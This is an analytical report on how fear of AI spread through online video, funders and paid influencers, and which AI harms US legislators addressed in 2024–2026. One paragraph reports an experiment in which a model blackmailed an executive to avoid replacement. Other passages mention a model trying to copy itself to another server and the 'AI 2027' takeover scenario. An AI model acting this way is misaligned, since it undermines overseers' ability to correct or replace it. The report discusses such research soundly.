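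Arvind Narayanan, the computer scientist who had analysed Twitter's ranking formula, said when the headline experiments appeared that he had been wrong about the distraction argument and had changed his mind over a year earlier. He thought that campaign groups had not been distracted either, and that since Biden's order, people concerned with safety and people concerned with ethics had often benefited from each other's work, though they were generally unwilling to work together.

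The best reply is that a law can satisfy the public's shared worry about AI while doing nothing to reduce one of the two risks, catastrophe or present harms. The table gives a rough judgment of how much some common proposals would help with each.

| Type of rule | Present harms | Catastrophic AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on sexual deepfakes | Directly | Hardly at all |
| Age limits for companion chatbots | Directly | Hardly at all |
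| Bias audits of hiring software | Directly | Very little |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Often | Often |
| Duty to report serious incidents | If the definition includes them | If near misses count |
| Liability for developers | Often | Only for disasters that leave someone to sue |
| Tests for help with biological weapons | Very little | Directly |
| Protection of models against theft | Very little | Directly |

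Campaigners on present harms and on catastrophic risk both have most to gain from whistleblower protection, incident reporting and some forms of liability, but the drafting matters. A duty to report only incidents that kill at least a hundred people would miss nearly all present harms. If the duty covered only completed harm, it would exclude a model's failed attempt to copy itself to another server.

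Sometimes a rule that reduces present harms raises the risk of catastrophe, or the reverse. Many researchers who study bias want companies to publish their models, so that outsiders can examine them and a few firms don't control the technology. People worried about catastrophe often want the most capable models kept secure, because nobody can recall a published model after someone finds it can help make a pathogen. A temporary halt to development would avoid this conflict and could slow several present harms, but it wouldn't stop people from using deepfake software they have already downloaded.

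## AI fear as online entertainment, and who pays for it, 2023–2026

There is no good public estimate of how much of the AI content on TikTok, YouTube and X warns of extinction and how much is about deepfakes, jobs or chatbots. An estimate would require a representative sample of posts, weighted by how many people saw them. X ended free data access for researchers in 2023, and TikTok gives data only to researchers it approves. Existing studies cover a single topic or a couple of forums, and they mostly count posts rather than viewers.

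### Posts about health, addiction and extinction

The broadest comparison of platforms, *AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), examined 21,773 items on language models and health from December 2022 to December 2024, taken from news sites, research press releases, YouTube, TikTok and Reddit. The tone was mostly positive and became more so. TikTok and Reddit users talked more about wellbeing and mental health than professional writers did, but less about risks. When people mentioned a risk, it was usually that a chatbot might give wrong information.

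On this subject, TikTok was not the more frightening place to read about AI. But many people find chatbots useful for health questions, which probably makes them less wary. The data also end eight months before the press reported Adam Raine's suicide.

Reddit also has forums where people describe their own trouble with AI. In *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026) used language models to assign a main theme to each of 2,428 posts from r/ChatbotAddiction and r/AIDangers. About 39% of the classified posts were about addiction, relapse, coping or damage to mental health, and 12% were about extinction or AI systems escaping control. Fear was concentrated in posts about control and technical risk. The percentages partly reflect how busy the two forums were and, judging by the counts, cover only about 1,185 of the posts.

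Much of the argument about AI on X is about pace. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) analysed millions of newspaper articles and Twitter posts from 2018 to 2024 and interviewed AI professionals. They identified three main debates: whether to slow AI down or speed it up, how developers make AI, and whether a system is a tool or something like a mind. Jokes about AI doom are very common, and mockery may have helped to spread the 5G rumour, but nobody seems to have counted the AI jokes.

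### News coverage by country and party

Researchers know more about AI fear in the news than in online entertainment. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used a language model to extract 47,731 negative effects of AI from articles published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Societal risks were the most common, followed by legal and rights-related risks, harmful content, and effects on people's thinking. Existential risk ranked fifth of the six categories, ahead of environmental harm.

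*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same researchers, compared six countries using different categories. "Socioeconomic and environmental" risks came first, though outlets in India and Israel gave them much less space than outlets in the other four countries did. Environmental harm came last in the other study but shared first place in this one because this one grouped it with jobs and inequality. Both samples left out most articles behind paywalls.

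Left-leaning American outlets wrote most about socioeconomic and environmental risks, while right-leaning ones wrote most about criminals and other malicious users. Hansen (2026), in *Woke AI is a big threat to free speech*, studied Fox News and found that it presented AI risk mainly as a Chinese threat, as overreach by the left, or as something individuals should handle themselves. Hansen calls this a "red-techno scare", a new form of anti-communism. That label is an interpretation, and Hansen openly wants a different kind of debate, but the three themes still matter for lawmaking. Presenting AI risk as a Chinese threat makes rules that slow American companies look dangerous, and presenting it as an individual responsibility makes rules look largely unnecessary.

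No comparable study shows what conservatives and liberals see about AI on TikTok or YouTube. Their feeds may differ more than newspapers do, because the platforms rank videos for each user. They may also differ less, because the same popular video can reach both groups.

### "AI 2027" from text to clip

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small research group led by the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, published "AI 2027", a month-by-month story about the near future. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds AI systems that speed up its own research, and China steals one of them. In one ending OpenBrain keeps racing, and in 2030 its AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the other ending the company slows down, and a small group of people ends up controlling an extremely powerful AI. Footnotes and long supplements explain the forecasts. The authors thought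 2027 was about the most likely single year for the crucial advances, but that the advances would probably come later.

That July, 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, released a roughly 35-minute film of the story. The organisation's *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means* (2025) said it was time for the broader public to join the conversation. The launch post by Chana and Aric, of the 80,000 Hours video team, said the aim was to "inform, entertain, and energize".

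The film kept the fictional company, the race with China and both endings, but dropped most of the footnotes and the workings of the forecasts. It added a charismatic former actor as presenter, cinematic lighting and an emotional finish, which changed the effect. One person who had already read the scenario commented under the launch post that watching it made them more emotional than reading it had.

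Critics said the film should have told viewers how much the dates depended on the authors' personal judgment, and that it made experts seem more united than they were. AI has since progressed fast enough to weaken the complaint that the dates were absurdly early, but the complaint about method still stands, because viewers who don't know how a forecast was made can't tell whether it was well reasoned or just lucky. Another critic objected that the film told a story without making an argument. 80,000 Hours seems to have partly agreed, since it later made a video setting out the whole case.

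The team had hoped the film would get 15,000 to 50,000 views. It had 8.9 million by December 2025 and later passed 10 million. The average view lasted about ten minutes, or 29% of the film, so at most 29% of views reached the end, where the story divides and the presenter discusses what to do. Most of the audience saw the build-up to a catastrophe but left before the alternative. After release, the team kept changing the title and thumbnail based on how viewers responded in YouTube's testing tool, and considered this crucial to the film's success.

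The team made short versions of the film for other platforms, and people outside the team made their own. This last step is harder to trace because nobody appears to have compared these clips with the film or added up their views.

Anthropic put AI models in a fictional office where they could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced, and one model did so in 96% of runs. According to Huxiu's *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* ("Who is making us anxious about AI", 2026), the researchers had deliberately removed every legitimate alternative, the rate under normal conditions was zero, and nobody had seen the behaviour in real use. Headlines and short videos reported the 96% and left out these details. Huxiu chose the example to support its thesis that AI anxiety is manufactured for money, but its criticism of the coverage is fair. The same criticism doesn't apply to the experiment, because removing the alternatives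 is a sensible way to test whether a model would ever resort to blackmail.

### Advertising and the price of attention

YouTube shares advertising income with creators. One maker of AI safety videos earned about $7 per 1,000 views on a 40-minute video and $4 on a ten-minute one, because YouTube places more advertisements in longer videos. At those rates, 8.9 million views would bring in $36,000 to $62,000. The "AI 2027" film cost about $160,000, including some 450 hours of staff time, so advertising would have paid for well under half of it even with such an unusually large audience. Creators of expensive videos therefore have a reason to look for grants and sponsors.

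Funders then want to know what they are buying. Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, proposed a measure modelled on the way charity evaluators compare health programmes:

quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

Qa is the value of the audience, usually between 0.1 and 100, where 1 is an average person. Qf is how well the video conveys something important compared with an average video by Robert Miles, an early AI safety YouTuber, and is usually between 0.01 and 10. Qm is how closely the message matches what the funder wants people to hear, from −1 to 1. Dividing the total by the cost gives a figure per dollar.

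People had watched the "AI 2027" film for about 1.4 million hours by December 2025, or 525 minutes per dollar before any adjustment for quality. The table compares this figure with other ways of getting attention.

| Way of getting attention | Viewer-minutes per dollar |
|---|---|
| "AI 2027" film, to December 2025 | 525 |
| 80,000 Hours' second film | about 150 |
| Good AI safety channels, adjusted for quality | 150–300 |
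| Paying people the world's average wage to watch | 10 |
| Paying YouTube to promote an existing video | 8 |
| A Super Bowl advertisement | 8 |

The last four rows are estimates by Abramovitch and Chen, and the last three exclude production costs. Good videos look like a bargain, and people have raised money on that basis. Mox's *The Creator Fellowship*, a pitch for a paid three-month programme for twenty video makers, called the opportunity "attention arbitrage" and cited about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar. An accelerator in San Francisco estimated that its first eleven fellows drew more than seven million views over eight weeks in early 2026.

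The adjusted figures are less trustworthy than the raw ones because Qa and Qf, within their normal ranges, can together change a result a millionfold. One creator replied that errors about his costs and viewing time had reduced his score from 389 to 18. Abramovitch invited corrections to the data but defended his cost figure, which counted unpaid work at the rate the creator was asking for. The creator also pointed out that podcast audiences often watch far less than the 33% assumed in the estimate, and that some channels pay to promote their episodes. Chen also has an interest in the subject because he co-founded Manifund, a funding platform that had supported at least one of the people he was rating.

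Averages are also a poor guide to the next grant because a few hits dominate them. 80,000 Hours' second film, about the Grok chatbot calling itself "MechaHitler", did less than a third as well per dollar as its first. More fundamentally, the formula measures time spent watching, not whether anyone changed their mind, wrote to a legislator or remembered the video a week later. 80,000 Hours said at the end of 2025 that it had not yet worked out how to measure those effects. Qm also depends entirely on who is paying, so a funder who wanted faster AI development could give the "AI 2027" film a Qm of −1 and count its 84 million minutes as harm.

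### Safety money

For about a decade, donors worried about AI mainly funded research and efforts to persuade elites. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described the move into social video as a change of strategy and gave figures that explain it. The videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. One video that ControlAI paid another creator to make got 1.6 million views, and an episode it sponsored of the popular science show SciShow got 1.8 million. People who have followed a creator for years will watch that creator's videos on subjects they would never have searched for.

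The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, has funded several kinds of storytelling. Its *Digital Media Accelerator* supports creators who raise awareness of AI developments, and The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that it had funded 30 projects. In May 2026 the institute announced $250,000 for the *AI Narrative Project*, which enlists storytellers to cover AI safety in the mass media.

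The institute's largest known campaign of this kind focused on a present harm. Huxiu reports that it spent $8 million on advertisements in key states, in which a mother told the story of her child's suicide to argue for AI regulation. The public relations firm running a related campaign, Protect What's Human, looked for builders, teachers, parents, musicians and veterans to make videos. This approach matches Trippenbach and colleagues' advice to campaign on children and jobs. It also means that an organisation best known for warning about extinction is paying to spread fear of present harms.

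### Industry money

Companies also pay creators, often just to sell a product. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is paying influencers to convince you to use ChatGPT* is about ordinary marketing, but many cheerful videos about homework and recipes probably calm people about AI more than any argument against regulation does.

Political messages came later. *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (Axios, October 2025) reported the launch of Build American AI, an offshoot of Leading the Future, the industry-funded group that spent heavily on the 2026 elections. Build American AI planned a multimillion-dollar issue advertising campaign for federal rather than state regulation.

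Influencers have posted similar messages, mostly without disclosing any payment. In November 2026 Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* identified more than 80 influencers on X who had probably been paid to promote articles about AI over the previous year or more. It found at least two dozen campaigns. The most common themes were that Anthropic and OpenAI were "woke", and that the Trump administration was right about China and AI chips, including Nvidia's sales. Only three of the promoted articles were cautious about AI.

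The links in the posts sent readers through a tracking address before they reached an article. Model Republic traced that address to Urban Legend, a marketing company that pays influencers for clicks or sign-ups, and many of the links also carried a tag naming the company. This is good evidence that the posts were part of Urban Legend's system, but weaker evidence of who ordered them. One post was labelled as an advertisement and mentioned Build American AI. The client for most of the others is unknown, and Nvidia didn't necessarily buy the posts that helped it. Urban Legend declined to comment. Model Republic is published by the Midas Project, a watchdog critical of AI companies, so it had more reason to look for money from the AI industry than from AI safety groups.

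These campaigns encouraged readers to fear a left-wing chatbot or a Chinese victory instead of an AI takeover. The themes are close to those Hansen found on Fox News. They were also flexible enough that one promoted article presented the sale of Nvidia's chips to China as a step towards American dominance.

### The charge that fear is manufactured

One version of the charge targets safety funders. On 5 September 2026 the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, who has a large YouTube audience, said in a video that someone had offered her money to tell viewers AI would kill them. According to Huxiu, a lobbying firm that would not name its client had already written the script, including which papers to cite and how afraid she should look. She refused, and said that people were also paying for optimism about AI and that most such deals stay secret.

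If her account is accurate, the offer was plainly an attempt to manufacture fear. Her account can't establish who was behind it or how many creators accepted similar offers. Grants like those of the Future of Life Institute are less troubling when the creator chooses what to say, and 80,000 Hours made its film under its own name. Paying to spread a warning is also different from inventing one. ControlAI's *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* contains the funders' best reply, which is that most of the lawmakers and journalists the group reaches have never heard the risk explained in plain terms, so the job is to "just tell the truth". ControlAI is describing its own success, but low awareness is quite plausible for a subject that so few voters rank highly.

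Money also can't explain all of the attention. Only about 4% of the traffic to the "AI 2027" film came from outside YouTube, 97% of those who rated it liked it, and far more people watched it than the organisation could have paid to reach. A better criticism is that funded videos make concern look more spontaneous than it is. A legislator who sees only the final number of posts can't tell whether a paid post prompted the others.

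The other version blames the AI companies. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don't believe AI will kill us all*, argues that apocalyptic announcements are a "tried-and-true way to build market hype" and influence regulation, while the public suffers from pollution, fake nude images and disinformation. Huxiu offers Anthropic's Project Glasswing as an example. Anthropic opened its model to twelve organisations, including Apple and Amazon's cloud business. On a single page, it announced that frontier AI had crossed a dangerous threshold and listed a price of $125 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text).

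A company that believed its model was dangerous might also give early access to the organisations that defend important software, and charge them for it. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, which seems to count against the idea that it wanted to profit from access, though companies often give free samples to win customers. The industry's political spending is harder to reconcile with the charge. Build American AI is connected to OpenAI's president and to prominent technology investors, according to Model Republic, and the influencer campaigns attacked "AI doomers". If fear of extinction mainly helped AI companies, their backers would have little reason to pay people to ridicule it.

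The companies don't all have the same interests, however. Anthropic may gain from seeming careful, while Nvidia gains from selling chips. A company can also impress investors with the power of its models while telling senators that strict rules are unnecessary. The charge is therefore plausible for some announcements by some firms, but it doesn't explain why Hawking, Bostrom and others with no AI product to sell were giving the same warning in 2014. Tenbarge goes too far in saying that the claims rest on "literally nothing", because some rest on published experiments, which outsiders can examine whatever the company hoped to gain from them.

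### Disclosure

American disclosure rules depend on what a paid post promotes. The Federal Trade Commission requires influencers to disclose clearly when a company has paid them to recommend a product, so an influencer paid to praise ChatGPT has to say so. Because the commission regulates commerce, its rules generally don't cover a paid video praising a bill on AI. The Federal Election Commission makes campaigns report what they spend, but it has not required influencers to label posts that a campaign bought. Many groups that pay for messages about legislation are non-profits that don't have to publish their donors. A viewer may therefore see no label, and even one who finds out which group paid may not learn who funds that group.

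The platforms have stricter rules, but enforcement depends heavily on creators telling the truth. YouTube asks creators to switch on a notice for paid promotion, and TikTok bans paid political content. NewsGuard's *Pay to Say* (October 2026) reported that 35% of the TikTok influencers it approached agreed to promote midterm candidates for money without disclosing the payment. The test was not about AI, and influencers who agreed might not have gone on to post, but there is no obvious reason creators would be more scrupulous about AI bills than about candidates.

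Since October 2025, the European Union has gone further by requiring paid messages designed to influence elections or legislation to carry a label naming the sponsor. These can include an influencer's post about an AI law. Grants are harder to classify because a creator funded for a year's work may make a video about a bill the funder never mentioned, and both can truthfully say that nobody paid for the video.

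## Which AI harms became law, 2024 to August 2026

The AI laws that American legislators passed between 2024 and August 2026 did not match the public's order of concern. In June and July 2026, the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,320 adults how AI would affect six areas of life over the next ten years. Respondents most often expected harm to privacy (69%), followed by children's safety online (61%) and jobs (58%). Congress still had not passed a general privacy law, and legislators had done little about jobs. But three states had passed laws on catastrophic AI risk, which very few voters consider a leading issue.

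### Sexual deepfakes

Fear of sexual deepfakes spread through stories about particular victims. In October 2023 a classmate of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas, used an app to make fake nude pictures of her and put them on Snapchat. The pictures stayed online for about nine months, until Senator Ted Cruz's office contacted Snapchat. In January 2024 fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X, where one post got about 45 million views. Cruz, a Republican, and Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Take It Down Act in June 2024.

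The TAKE IT DOWN Act passed the Senate unanimously, according to ZwillGen's *Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery on Your Platform?* (2025), and the House by 409 votes to 2. President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025. It is now a federal crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or AI-made, and platforms have 48 hours to remove them after a victim asks. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) explains that the criminal ban applied at once, while platforms had a year to prepare. The FTC (2026), which enforces the removal duty, puts the maximum civil penalty at $53,088 per violation.

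Almost nobody wanted to defend the images. Large platforms backed the bill, and Melania Trump's campaign for it made it easy for Republicans to support. Digital rights groups warned that people would use removal requests against lawful speech, a reasonable objection but a hard one to make in a hearing with a teenage victim. The act doesn't restrict the apps that make the images, so it covers only part of the harm. Its removal duty also took effect too late for the wave of sexualised images that X's chatbot Grok produced around New Year 2026.

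### Chatbots and children

Lawsuits by bereaved parents did the most to spread fear of chatbots. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had become attached to one of its chatbots. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. Both lawsuits quoted the boys' conversations with the chatbots, so people could read some of the evidence themselves. Garcia and Raine's father testified before a Senate subcommittee in September 2025. In the Annenberg survey, 66% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans expected AI to make children less safe online, a fairly small gap for American politics.

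California's SB 243, by Democratic state senator Steve Padilla, took effect on 1 January 2026. Companies that offer companion chatbots must tell users they are talking to software if a reasonable person could be misled. They must also have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must suggest a break at least every three hours and take steps to prevent sexual content. People harmed by a violation can sue. Padilla introduced the bill in January 2025, so Raine's case can't have prompted it, though the case probably helped the bill in the final votes.

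Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 in October 2025 and vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, on the same day. AB 1064 would have kept children from using companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or other dangerous behavior. Technology companies lobbied hard against it, and Newsom said it might amount to a ban on chatbots for minors. Supporters of both bills cited the same teenagers' deaths, so sympathy for the victims can't explain why only the milder bill became law.

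Congress moved more slowly. In October 2025 Senators Hawley and Blumenthal proposed banning AI companions for minors, and Steptoe, a law firm, describes a 2026 proposal by Senator Marsha Blackburn that also covered such companions. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) reported on 17 September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. The House had passed a bill on 16 September on who pays for the electricity that data centres use.

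### The turn against data centres

Opinion changed fastest on data centres, the warehouses of servers that train and run AI models. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that Heatmap, Echelon Insights and Gallup all found that opinion shifted in February and March 2026, from a roughly even three-way split to majority opposition. In Annenberg's surveys, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% in February and March to 61% in June and July. Most respondents took part both times, and opposition among them rose by 12.5 percentage points, so the increase wasn't caused by a change in who was surveyed. The Quinnipiac University Poll had already found 65% opposed in March. Annenberg's first figure was probably lower because 30% chose a neutral answer.

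General pessimism about AI did not rise at the same time. Between the two Annenberg surveys, the share expecting AI to be bad for the country went from 42% to 39%, and the share saying government had done too little to regulate it went from 65% to 68%. Both changes were within the margin of error. Much of the backlash therefore seems to have been about the data centers rather than AI itself. In the Quinnipiac poll, opponents cited electricity costs (72%), water use (64%) and noise (41%), but the poll offered only those three reasons, so it didn't measure how many also objected to what the data centers were used for.

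This fear spread more through petitions, council meetings and electricity bills than through experts. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) found that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of the year, roughly as much as in all of 2025. The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 (Fortune, 2026). Data Center Watch sells longer versions of its findings, so it has a reason to make the trend look dramatic. Its total also combines cancelled projects with ones that may only open late.

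Before national opinion turned, several states had already begun making large electricity users pay for their own grid connections, so that households would not bear the cost. *Data Centers*, a presentation for the National Conference of State Legislatures (McWard, 2026), lists such laws from Maryland, Oregon, Minnesota and Utah in 2025 and Idaho in 2026. The four laws from 2025 came before the backlash that polls recorded in spring 2026, so that backlash can't have caused them.

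The statewide pauses came afterwards, and the backlash is a much better explanation for them. On 14 July 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul of New York, who was running for re-election, stopped state permits for the largest data centres for up to a year. The state lost little from the pause because companies had not been building the largest ones there (Izaguirre, 2026, *New York, a state without nearly any data centers*).

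Texas is a harder test because it had much more investment to lose. In November 2025 Governor Greg Abbott joined Google to announce a $40 billion investment in the state. On 3 August 2026 he told regulators to stop approving data centres until they had audited every pending project. Jones Day's *Texas Pauses Data Center Approvals for Statewide Audit, Stops Short of Ban* (2026) distinguishes this from a prohibition. Fortune reported that about 1,800 projects were stalled. Later that month Abbott said the companies had "dug their own grave" by failing to win over communities, according to Axios' *Data centers "dug their own grave," says Texas Gov. Greg Abbott* (2026). Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat who had celebrated a $20 billion Amazon project, also imposed new restrictions.

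Lawmakers in 14 states besides New York considered a pause, and by July six of those bills had failed and a governor had vetoed another, according to figures in S&P Global. Maine's governor issued the veto because she wanted to save a project in a town that had lost its mill. McWard counts 38 states that still offered data centres tax incentives, although a typical data centre has only 10 to 20 permanent jobs.

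The rate rules closely match the complaint about electricity bills, but neither they nor the pauses require anyone to test whether an AI model is dangerous. A long national halt might slow AI development, but a company that can't build in Texas may be able to build in another state or abroad.

### Jobs and bias

Fear about jobs spread through layoff announcements, forecasts by company heads and viral essays. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years. In a February 2026 essay on X that drew tens of millions of views, the entrepreneur Matt Shumer compared the moment to the weeks before the Covid-19 pandemic. In Quinnipiac polls, the share of Americans expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026.

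The laws that followed were narrow. California's AB 2602, which the actors' union supported, limits contracts that let a studio replace a performer with a digital copy. No comparable rule would suit accountants or programmers. Banning layoffs would be drastic, retraining is expensive, and it is hard to prove that AI caused a particular dismissal. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt data-centre construction until Congress passed AI laws, including protection against job displacement. S&P Global said the bill's breadth and vagueness suggested "theatrics".

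Bias has received less viral attention. Academic research, investigative journalism and lawsuits by rejected applicants spread most of the concern. A Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025 found that 55% of Americans were highly concerned about biased decisions by AI. Colorado passed the broadest law in May 2024, which required companies that make or use AI for important decisions, such as hiring and lending, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination.

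Colorado postponed the law's start to June 2026. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, recounts that Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April 2026 and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. The state's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement the same day, and a court blocked it three days after that. Legislators then moved to replace the law with a narrower one, and in August the attorney general proposed rules to implement Colorado's requirements, according to Proskauer. A simpler Illinois law did take effect, in January 2026. It amends the state's civil rights act to bar employers from using AI in ways that discriminate.

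### Catastrophic risk

Warnings of catastrophe reached the public through expert statements, podcasts and films such as the one based on "AI 2027". California, New York and Illinois responded with similar laws for the largest developers of frontier AI:

- **California's SB 53**, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers.
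- **New York's RAISE Act**, signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 and shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours.
- **Illinois's SB 315**, signed on 6 July 2026, adds a yearly audit by an independent body, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe as going significantly further than the other two. Its whistleblower rules start in January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

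Specialists made these laws possible by having a workable text ready. After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the experts he had appointed recommended the three duties that Wiener then put into SB 53. Legislators in other states could then copy SB 53. In Illinois, Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI helped them, according to *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026).

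The largest companies had little reason to oppose the laws. Sixteen of them had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, and the laws mostly made that promise binding. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill. TechNet, a group of technology executives, objected that auditors would have to make highly subjective judgments without national standards. The bill still passed the House unanimously, and only five senators voted against it.

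Low public attention probably helped these laws pass and also kept them mild. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that organised business usually gets its way on subjects most voters ignore. That fits New York, where Hochul insisted on changes that removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also fits the Illinois audits. Wisor told Dougherty that an auditor checks only whether a company is following its own framework, so a developer could comply and still release something risky.

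Public opinion made it politically safe to vote for any moderate AI law. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* found that majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans thought government had done too little to regulate AI. The Illinois sponsors also avoided relying on hypothetical disasters. Representative Daniel Didech cited what he called the first AI-inspired mass shooting and an attack on a water utility.

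### Three explanations

| Harm | Public concern | How fear mainly spread | Main laws and dates | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes | Not in the Annenberg survey | Stories of schoolgirls and a celebrity | Take It Down Act, May 2025; platform duties from May 2026 | Removal within 48 hours; publishing is a crime |
| Chatbots and children | 61% expect AI to harm children's safety online | Lawsuits and parents' testimony | California's SB 243, January 2026 | Disclosure, suicide procedure, breaks for minors |
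| Data centres | 61% oppose new ones in their area | Electricity bills, petitions, local meetings | Rate rules from 2025; pauses in New York (July 2026) and Texas (August 2026) | Large users pay grid costs; approvals stop for a time |
| Jobs | 58% expect harm | Forecasts, layoffs, viral essays | Narrow laws only | Limits on digital copies of performers |
| Bias | 55% highly concerned (2025) | Research, journalism, lawsuits | Colorado AI Act, May 2024; blocked April 2026 | Reasonable care to prevent discrimination |
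| Catastrophic risk | 27% think extinction likely, but few make it a priority | Expert statements, podcasts, films | SB 53, January 2026; RAISE and SB 315, January 2027 | Safety frameworks, incident reports, audits in Illinois |

There was more fear about jobs and privacy than about catastrophic risk, but the strength of the resulting laws did not follow that order. Fear does help explain the data-centre pauses, because governors who had courted the industry changed course within months of public opinion turning. Voters who opposed a data centre could also see who was responsible and complain to an elected official about a particular building. People afraid of losing their jobs had no equally obvious demand to make.

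Identifiable victims clearly helped the laws on deepfakes and chatbots pass. But they were not enough to save AB 1064 or Colorado's bias law, which had identifiable victims in the rejected job applicants who sued under their own names. The catastrophic-risk laws passed even though no one had suffered the main harm they were meant to prevent.

The best single explanation is that legislators passed rules that were easy to write and had few organised opponents. A failed Utah bill supports this. Its Republican sponsor proposed transparency rules for frontier developers, with penalties capped at $1 million (The Next Web, 2026). Voter concern was probably about equally low in Utah and Illinois, which passed a stricter law. But the White House lobbied against the Utah bill, and Utah's Republican legislature had more reason to listen than Illinois's Democratic one.

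This explanation is partly circular, because sponsors often weaken a bill until its opponents give up. Wiener's second bill met less resistance than his first because it required less. Ease of passage may therefore explain the laws' contents better than it explains which harms they cover. The explanation also fits data centres poorly, since some of the world's richest companies wanted to build them. Six kinds of harm are too few to choose between the three explanations with any confidence.

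### Rising concern and low priority

*AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026), by the Democratic polling firm Blue Rose Research, found that AI had risen in importance more than any other issue over the previous year but still ranked 29th of 39. A later Blue Rose presentation, *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), put AI 30th of 40. Blue Rose measured importance by having people choose between issues, much as Trippenbach and colleagues had people choose between messages.

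In *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), ITIF, a Washington think tank that generally opposes strict technology rules, accuses Blue Rose of slanting its survey. It objects that Blue Rose gave more prominence to the 69% who thought an AI smarter than humans would be mostly harmful than to an almost even split between optimists and pessimists. It also points out that Blue Rose tested an advertisement claiming AI would eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, a figure with no credible basis. These criticisms are fair, but they don't affect the ranking, which weakens the case for politicians to campaign on AI.

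One reason for the low ranking is that people expect AI to hurt somebody else. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 70% of adults expected fewer jobs, but only 30% of workers were concerned that AI would make their own obsolete. Blue Rose found a higher share, 56%, concerned that they or a relative would lose a job to AI within a year, but only 52% concerned about a job loss in the family for any reason. The second figure should be at least as high as the first because it includes jobs lost to AI, so mentioning AI seems to have added some of the worry.

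Voters also had trouble using the issue to choose between parties. Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight subjects better or worse than Trump. On AI regulation, 24% answered "about the same", the largest share for any subject. Even someone who cares deeply about AI has little reason to vote on it if the candidates seem alike. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a Manhattan primary in June 2026 in which rival AI groups spent $27 million on one candidate, who lost to a man promising much the same AI rules.

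The ranking may understate AI's political weight, though. Blue Rose argues that voters see AI and the cost of living as parts of one problem. A voter angry that a data centre has raised their electricity bill may choose "cost of living" from the list, and one afraid of being replaced by AI may choose "jobs". Governors responding to the first voter would still be restricting AI companies.

### Preemption

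The attempt in Congress to override state AI laws tested whether public pressure could protect them. In May 2025 the House narrowly passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The opponents included 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general and legislators from all 50 states, according to Inside Privacy. Senator Blackburn argued that the ban would undermine laws protecting children and privacy. She and Senator Cruz agreed on a five-year version with exemptions, but the deal collapsed. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the whole provision.

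The senators were less united than the margin suggests. Once the deal failed, the provision was bound to lose, and even Cruz voted to remove it. Much of the pressure came from state officials defending their powers and from consumer and child-safety groups, not from voters in general. When Annenberg asked in early 2026 who should lead on regulating AI, 52% chose the federal government and 15% chose the states. Many Americans might therefore accept a national law that replaced state laws, if it contained real rules.

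House Republicans tried again to override state AI laws through the annual defence bill at the end of 2025 but failed, according to Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws*. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. A president can't repeal a state law, so the order told the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and the Commerce Department to list "onerous" ones. States with listed laws could lose federal broadband money. According to Jung, only the Justice Department met its deadline, and the Commerce Department had not published its list by late June 2026. The court victory over Colorado's bias law was the order's main concrete result. The White House also pressured Republican allies in Florida and Utah, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026).

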